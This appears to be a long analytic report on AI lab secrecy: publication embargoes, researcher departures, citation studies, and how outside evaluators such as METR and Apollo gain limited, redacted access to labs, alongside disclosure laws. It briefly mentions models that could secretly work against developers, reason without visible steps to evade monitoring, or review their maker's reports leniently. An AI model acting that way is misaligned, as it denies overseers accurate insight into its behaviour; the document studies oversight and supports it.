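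UK law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health or safety, or a similar failure. This protects a researcher who reveals a dangerous fault in a product. It probably doesn't protect one who says that her old lab wastes its computing power on a bad idea, although other researchers might find that very useful.

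### The price of silence

*The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, cites a 2004 study in which the economist Scott Stern found that firms that forbid publishing have to pay scientists more. Stern studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each one received. Jobs that allowed more science paid less, even when he left out offers from universities.

The comparison within each person is essential, as an invented example shows.

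| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | $110,000 and $110,000 | $130,000 |
| Weaker biologist | $70,000 | $85,000 and $85,000 |
| Average offer | about $97,000 | $100,000 |

Both biologists would give up 15% to 18% of their pay to publish, but offers that allow publishing are only 3% lower on average than offers that don't. The stronger biologist gets higher offers of every kind and more offers from firms that allow publishing, which raises the average for those firms and hides most of the discount. Seeing the full discount requires comparing offers made to the same person, and Stern's result also depended on that comparison.

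An average can also hide large differences between people. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of pay, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. In an earlier survey, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists what pay they would require at firms that differed only in their publishing rules, and found that some saw publishing as a burden.

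A lab can therefore keep its research secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind giving up publishing. But in the larger survey, candidates who thought they were very able, or who trained at top universities, wanted more money to give it up. A lab that hires only people who don't mind may miss some of the best researchers.

These studies are a better guide to why researchers differ than to how much employers must pay them today. Stern studied real job offers, but they were made to biologists more than twenty years ago. The doctoral candidates answered questions about imaginary jobs, and probably few of them had current AI salaries in mind. In the Census data, measured in 2015 dollars, the pay of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while that of the top academics reached only $392,000. Nobody knows whether a scientist who would give up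 $15,000 of a $100,000 salary in order to publish would also give up 15% of $1.94 million, which is $291,000, or still only $15,000. If the amount stayed at $15,000, publication rules would have almost no effect on where the best-paid researchers work.

### Did publication rules drive people out of DeepMind?

DeepMind's recent staff losses offer a rough test. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which in August 2026 compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki calculated each company's arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people it hired in a period divided by the number who left.

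| Lab | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | 27% |
| DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | — |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

DeepMind was still growing in 2026, hiring two people for each one it lost. Its figure covers a later period than the other labs' figures, so they are only roughly comparable.

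The ratio also mixes up how many people leave with how fast a lab hires. Suppose that two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 200 replacements and the other 1,500, their ratios are 2 and 15, although their staff are equally likely to leave. Given a lab's growth rate g and its ratio r, the share of staff who leave in a year is about

g / (r − 1)

That gives about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are crude because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. They suggest that Anthropic keeps its researchers unusually well and that fast hiring alone doesn't explain its ratio.

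Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise at DeepMind in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because 19.2% of leavers in the past year specialised in these areas and only 15.6% of joiners did. But if DeepMind hired 200 people while 100 left, it would have gained about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% in about three years, but this could have happened without DeepMind hiring fewer people, as other companies expanded there.

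Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is only weak evidence. Google began putting products before papers in 2023 and DeepMind's six-month embargo became public in 2025, but the reported ratios cover only one quarter before the embargo and one well after it, so they don't show when the decline began.

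Much else changed in those years. Staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and about colleagues who left for OpenAI or Anthropic to get shares before those companies went public. They were frustrated that Google had fallen behind its rivals and missed deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal. Some people in London were also upset that power seemed to be moving to California, though Google denied this shift.

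The simplest version of Hurd's explanation doesn't fit well with where people went. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. All three also restrict what their staff publish, so someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would be unlikely to choose any of them. The figures don't cover the other 40%, many of whom might have gone to universities or nonprofits.

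The publication rules could still have contributed to departures in a way that fits Stern's finding. Suppose a DeepMind researcher earns $400,000 and values the freedom to publish at $100,000 a year. A rival that doesn't let her publish offers $450,000, and she stays. When DeepMind stops her from publishing, her job is worth $100,000 less to her, and she takes the rival's offer. The change in the rules caused her departure, even though she moved to another secretive lab and would probably tell an interviewer that she left for the money.

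Separating the causes would require comparing DeepMind researchers whose papers the embargo covered with similar colleagues whose papers it didn't, before and after the rule changed. The team behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a difficult case for Hurd. The reported embargo covered generative AI, so it seems less likely to have affected protein research, yet 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left. DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, some of them to Gemini, and the reassignment may have mattered more to them than the time it took to publish.

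One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". For them, the publication rules may have been one part of a less attractive job. Newer recruits to Anthropic knew from the start that it kept much of its research private, so the people most likely to object may never have applied.

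### Why Miles Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage is one of the few researchers who have publicly named publication limits as a reason for leaving a frontier lab. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and helped write several versions of its publication policy, but he came to find its limits too restrictive.

Brundage gave two other reasons for leaving. He wanted to be less biased about OpenAI, which he found hard while working closely with people there every day, and he thought he had already given its leaders most of the advice he had. He said he could not easily rank his reasons. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested another reason. OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's role over the years as it hired senior policy staff, and he had just lost his economics team to one of them. Brundage did not mention this as a motive, but it would also fit the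 timing.

His account makes the trade-off unusually clear because he argued for both choices. He expected to lose some information about the latest systems, but thought public information was enough to justify urgency. He believed safety and security researchers had more reason than policy researchers to work inside a lab. This makes sense because an engineer needs access to a model to fix it, while a policy expert who recommends a law needs people to believe she is independent.

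Researchers who leave a lab can keep some access. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early use of its models. He hadn't decided whether to accept when he announced his departure, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. The economist Tom Cunningham also went to work outside industry when he left OpenAI a year later.

### What happens to research after the move

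Career studies can show whether researchers' public work improves after they join a company. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to follow about 60,000 researchers, 8% of whom moved from academia to industry. They matched each mover with an academic who had worked in the same field for the same number of years and had a similar record of papers and citations, then compared how the two researchers' citation ranks changed after the move. The ranks range from 0 for the fewest citations that year to 1 for the most.

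In a model that allows the effect to change over time, a mover's advantage after t years is

0.080 − 0.007t

Researchers' rank rises by about 8 percentage points after they move to industry. The gain shrinks to 4.5 points after five years and disappears after about eleven, though Jurowetzki and colleagues say roughly ten. The formula behind these figures assumes a steady decline, and few people who moved during the deep learning boom could have spent ten years in industry by 2020.

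A follow-up study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that research tended to become less novel and less influential after researchers moved to industry. The study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey. The longer researchers had worked in industry, the less disruptive their papers were. A paper is disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on.

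Neither study can show whether the researchers themselves got worse. A scientist who makes her best discovery at a lab and posts it only in a chat channel gets no citations for it. If the lab withholds more of her valuable work as she becomes more senior, her public record will decline even as her judgement improves. Jurowetzki and colleagues also mention specialised development work and burnout as possible causes.

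Jurowetzki and colleagues identified employers from the affiliations printed on papers, so their study misses researchers who joined a company and never published again, the people whom secrecy affected most. The Census study avoids this problem because it uses employment records. Both studies mostly cover a period when Google and Meta still published freely, so they may understate how much joining a frontier lab now would shrink a researcher's public record. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, so they can't say how much higher pay contributed to the flow into industry.

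Companies also attract particular kinds of people. Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Roach and Sauermann's *A taste for science?* (2010) found that doctoral students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" than those who prefer academia, and care more about salary and access to resources. Differences between lab researchers and academics may therefore predate their jobs.

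### Better taste or local taste?

A researcher who sees hundreds of experiments a year should become better at predicting how the next one will turn out. It is harder to know whether her predictions would hold at another lab. Her colleagues share the same code, data and chips, so a method may work for them because of something peculiar to their lab.

Suppose that she wants to estimate how often a certain kind of idea works. She has seen n results, the true success rate at her lab is p, and the rate elsewhere typically differs from it by s. When she uses her experience to predict results elsewhere, her typical error is

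√(s² + p(1 − p)/n)

Let p be 20% and s be 10 percentage points.

| Results she has seen | Typical error at her own lab | Typical error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 10 points |

A researcher who has seen 100 results from her own lab is much better at predicting what will happen, both there and elsewhere, than an academic who has seen four. Further results from the same lab make her predictions there almost perfect but hardly improve her predictions elsewhere. She would learn more from a few experiments at a second lab, which is one argument for letting researchers change employers.

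Papers contain only faint signs of such narrowing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers 2% more often than papers with other kinds of funding, and that they cite newer work. This comparison is based on who funded the research, and many researchers with company funding work at universities.

Rivals' eagerness to hire DeepMind staff suggests that the researchers' judgement is useful elsewhere. But a lab might pay just as much for someone who remembers which data mixture worked, or to keep her from a competitor. One test would be whether recruits still choose experiments well after two years, when the methods they brought with them are out of date.

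Better evidence would come from asking researchers to predict experimental results just before they join a lab and again two years later. The experiments should come from their new employer, a rival lab and a university. A matched group who stayed in academia would predict the results of the same experiments. If the movers improved on all three kinds of experiment, their taste would have improved in general, whereas improvement only on their own lab's experiments would mean they had learned how that lab works. Labs could do part of this now by checking whether researchers who arrive from a rival propose fewer successful experiments at first than they do later.

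### An academic weighs an offer

Ruth, a hypothetical machine learning professor, has an offer from a frontier lab. She lists five questions she wants to answer in the next two years. For each, she estimates how likely she would be to learn the answer at the lab, how likely the lab would then be to let her publish it, and how likely she would be to answer it at her university, where she would publish whatever she found.

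| Question | Learns the answer inside | May publish it, if she learns it | Answers and publishes it at her university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do process rewards help very large models? | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Which optimizer is best for large models? | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Does cheating in training lead to other misbehaviour? | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Do people become dependent on chatbots? | 50% | 20% | 30% |
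| Why do neural networks generalise to new examples? | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The lab has probably tried process rewards already, so she expects to find the answer in an old memo, but the lab would be reluctant to share it with rivals. She is more hopeful about publishing on cheating, because Anthropic has done so, but she would have to leave out the training tasks. She could settle the question about dependence with the lab's user records if she got permission to see them, though the reviewers might not like the answer. The last question is theoretical, so inside access wouldn't help much, and product deadlines would leave her less time to think about it.

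Ruth adds up the chances and expects to learn 3.4 answers at the lab and 1.5 at her university. She then multiplies the first two percentages in each row and adds the results, which shows that the public would get about 1.3 answers from her at the lab. If she moved, she would learn more than twice as much herself, but the public would learn slightly less from her.

A researcher's choice about whether to join a lab depends on what she wants to do with the answers she would get there. If she wants to make the lab's models safer, an unpublished answer may be nearly as useful as a published one, provided her colleagues act on it. An answer she can't share is worth much less if she wants to teach students which problems are worth their time. After leaving the lab, she could still steer a student away from a bad project, but she might not be able to say why, and he would have to trust her.

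The estimates also depend on terms she can negotiate before signing. If the lab agreed in writing to let her publish her work on dependence whatever she found, the 20% in that row might rise to 80%, and the expected number of public answers would go up from 1.3 to 1.6, slightly more than at her university. She should also ask when an embargo starts, whether a non-compete would keep her out of other labs, and what she may say about the company after leaving. If the answers are bad, she could look for work with an outside evaluator that sends its staff into labs, which might give her some of the access without making her the lab's employee.

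## How outside reviewers get partial access

An external evaluator is an organisation that a lab allows to see non-public information to assess the lab's models or practices. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is one example. Its staff see information a lab would never put in a paper, but the lab has a lot of influence over what they see and may repeat in public.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company lets in outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this evidence to the evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public.

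### From agreed scope to published report

The lab and the evaluator first agree on a scope. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and some of those reviews covered only one section. The scope can matter more than anything that follows, because an evaluator can answer every question within it honestly and still miss a problem outside it. When OpenAI signed up METR in November 2026 to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, it acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey.

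The lab then shares confidential material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its draft both in full and with redactions (specified information removed before publication). An evaluator with both versions can check whether the public one still supports the report's conclusion.

Outside reviewers may have to press a lab for material. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. Such gaps are harder to notice when a whole category of evidence is absent.

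Once the evaluator has a draft, the lab comments on it and asks for redactions. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. Sato, a METR researcher, said the redactions to METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected the report's conclusions or tone. An academic who studies how models reason might still have wanted the longer extracts more than the conclusions.

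Finally, the evaluator publishes the report with a statement about what the lab removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with this statement, and a later table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers at least know that the withheld evidence exists and that METR's conclusions depend on it, whereas when a lab refuses to publish a paper, outsiders usually can't tell that anything was withheld.

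### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

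The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A contract Reuters saw already let a lab stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

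Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

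The evaluators had set out their own position in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute for AI evaluation. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier lab owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
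2. Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and the redaction process has a time limit.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach them.
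5. Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Even this letter lets labs redact intellectual property, so the dispute was partly about how much that exception covers. Another person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model harder to monitor, a lab without a veto can't remove that conclusion. But it may be able to remove the description of the method and the scores before and after, which readers would need to judge the warning.

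### Anthropic's three tiers

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. On 14 October METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and said it was developing three tiers of access. The table combines details from NDTV, which carried Reuters' report, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

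| Tier | Who is in it | What they see | Must Anthropic approve publication? | What Anthropic may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for a narrow investigation, such as the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Yes | In effect anything, since it must approve the report |
| Second | Nobody named in either report | More than the first tier | No | Specified information; evaluators may publicly object |
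| Third | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, using company laptops and office space | No | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and architecture details; METR may publicly object |

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

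NDTV reported that even METR's six staff have no access to model architecture. CNA, which ran an earlier version of the Reuters story, wrote that Anthropic could redact "certain model architecture details" from METR's reports. Both rules could apply, because reviewers who work in the building and talk to engineers will probably learn a few details without seeing the full design. The exclusion limits what METR can check. If a new architecture let a model reason without writing down its steps, METR would have to infer this from the model's behaviour or rely on what Anthropic's staff told it.

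The first tier falls short of the standard in the evaluators' letter, because an organisation that needs approval to publish doesn't have full editorial control. Anthropic treats this tier as a probationary stage and said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Testing whether a new partner can keep secrets is reasonable, but a new evaluator also has the strongest reason to please Anthropic, which will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

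Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly better than it is, because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has no legal duty to keep it.

OpenAI's terms from November are more restrictive in several ways. Apollo Research, which assesses whether models could secretly work against their developers, has a team of six there for four months. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may redact confidential evidence for it. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks and may not publish its results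 about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

### What private access let METR say

METR's reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research are the best public examples of what private access can add. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR saw additional non-public material and, in a review published on 8 May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

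Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also said that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

A simple calculation shows why sample size matters. If all n people in a random sample answer no to a question, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

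1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a hypothetical sample of 20 people, that is 14%. A reader who sees "nobody said yes" might conclude that nobody at the company would say yes, although one employee in seven might.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This error would matter little in the invented sample, since the limit for 19 people is 15%. But someone with only a summary of the answers would be unlikely to notice the error.

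METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them. Private access helped METR explain why the argument was weak, but METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that became available to anyone after the release.

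METR published two versions of this review. The original assessed the report as METR first received it, while METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make. In both, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended reading the original, and each version has an appendix explaining how they differ. Publishing both versions is unusually helpful because Anthropic's corrections would otherwise have hidden some of the faults that prompted them. In 2020, outsiders learned what had changed in Google's papers only because Reuters obtained the drafts.

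On 5 November METR published both a review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's August risk report and its own assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could now gather evidence itself and draw its own conclusions, whereas in May it had mostly judged an argument that Anthropic had written.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises what METR could say. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, its combined index of capability tests, had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. It also disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, a month before the company published its own curve.

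METR learned far more than an outsider could have learned from Anthropic's products, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR wrote that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share those conclusions, and it described every redaction that was important to them as far as it could without revealing the protected information.

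A right to redact any non-public information is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because the investigation followed older terms. It lasted 11 weeks, so it must have begun by 20 August, well before the October agreement. METR's later reports will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps to the new limits.

The redactions also leave readers with some of the weaker evidence. METR reported that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR may have had good reasons to give the polls some weight this time, but readers can't tell how much METR's conclusions depend on them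 without the evidence Anthropic removed.

### Claude reviews Anthropic's report

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the draft of its August 2026 risk report, and gave the model access to internal information. The model's review criticised the redactions.

Anthropic could have left out the criticism of its own redactions, so publishing it counts slightly in the company's favour, but it is still weak evidence that the review was independent. Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could read, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. The company could also have run the review several times and published the version it preferred. Training might make a model lenient towards its developer, or it might lead the model to raise a few mild objections to any document, because users like reviews that seem balanced.

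METR can at least refuse a job, hire its own experts and publish a complaint if a lab treats it badly, but a Claude model can do these things only if Anthropic arranges it. The model's review would be more convincing if an outside group chose the model's instructions and Anthropic agreed in advance to publish all its answers. Even then, the model might miss the same problems as Anthropic's staff, because they built it.

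Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its public mission, could also request an external review of the August report. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so and recommends that it do so next time. Someone other than the managers whose work was being reviewed would then choose the evaluator.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

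An evaluator may soften its findings without being asked. METR and Redwood admitted that concern about deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls when they wrote, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report.

This concern would affect even an evaluator that cared only about the public. Suppose it expects to do five more reviews at a lab, and a blunt paragraph adds a 10% chance of losing them all. By including the paragraph, the evaluator would lose half a review on average. If it thinks readers would gain less from the paragraph than the public would from half a review, it will write something milder. Its reports would then each understate problems a little, and readers would have no way to correct for it.

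Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations can't prevent labs from using the prospect of future access as leverage. He also says the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating for a job at the lab they were assessing.

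*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) first describes close ties between the forum's twelve member organisations, the AI industry, and charities that support effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, since few people can assess a frontier model without having worked with one. They also don't show which way an evaluator is likely to err. A former employee may be loyal to the company or may have left because she distrusted it, and a donor worried about catastrophe may prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones.

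METR's record gives some evidence against the simplest version of this criticism. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it would probably survive if one lab turned it away, though money can't buy access to a model. But METR's verdict in May didn't hurt Anthropic much, because METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how a lab treats an embedded evaluator who concludes that the lab should stop training its best model.

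### What academics get

METR's reports are more useful to academics than a lab's silence. Students who had assumed that Anthropic was advancing simply by buying more chips now have good reason to doubt it. They can also learn from the reports which risks deserve attention, but not which training methods produced the faster progress, which ones failed, or how METR's staff weighed the evidence they saw.

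The reports also do little to train the student's research taste. If METR's staff read write-ups of 200 experiments inside a lab and publish the conclusion that AI is speeding up the lab's research, they have had 200 chances to notice that they were wrong about something. The student has had only one, and he can't tell which of his beliefs about particular methods to change.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to just verify companies' claims, and that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the hard scientific questions for themselves, and would have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying. She argued that publishing the evidence would let competitors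 copy safety practices that work, let academics take part in setting standards, and let readers tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one.

METR's assessment in November fell well short of this ideal. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside opinions are most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous, because another scientist might notice an explanation both groups missed. Replacing the evidence with a trusted summary would have lost much less if the evidence had been clear.

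Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came closer, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. METR included an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code. A lab can probably be open more easily when the investigation is about an attack, since it can describe what its agents did wrong without explaining how it trained them. An investigation into why a lab's research is speeding up has to cover the methods that rivals most want to copy.

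Evaluators may develop excellent judgement about frontier research. They would learn the most by comparing several labs, but the ban discussed in October on working at two labs at once would delay those comparisons. When METR's staff later teach or advise students, they may be no freer than former lab employees to explain what they know.

In their letter, the evaluators ask companies to treat embedded evaluation as a complement to, not a replacement for, greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. An academic might learn more from the training logs of a model that no longer matters commercially than from another summary of a current model. None of the evaluation agreements described here provides for releasing such logs.

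### What the law requires labs to disclose

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should work. Laws in California, New York and the European Union impose duties, but much of the information they require goes only to regulators.

| Law | What the public gets | What regulators get |
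|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played | Reports of critical safety incidents; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of models |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework and reports on new models, much as in California | Reports of safety incidents, generally within 72 hours |
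| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data; where necessary, shortened versions of safety frameworks and model reports | Technical documentation on request, including architecture and training methods; full frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code; reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 is the most relevant of the three to unreleased models, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This description is similar to METR's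 statement about redactions, except that the company writes it about its own report.

SB 53 requires a lab to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to hire any. The EU code generally calls for independent external evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company can show that its model is as safe as one that has already passed.

The laws also depend on thresholds that a more efficient lab might stay under. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. If his figure includes all the training that California counts, the law did not require a report on those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The EU presumes that a model trained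 with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This lower threshold would cover more of the Claude models.

European regulators can legally request architectural details that Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded staff. The regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, so academics gain no direct access to those details. None of the three laws requires a lab to publish its failed experiments, ablations or the full recipe for a model. When OpenAI released its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, it disclosed more to the public than any of these laws requires.
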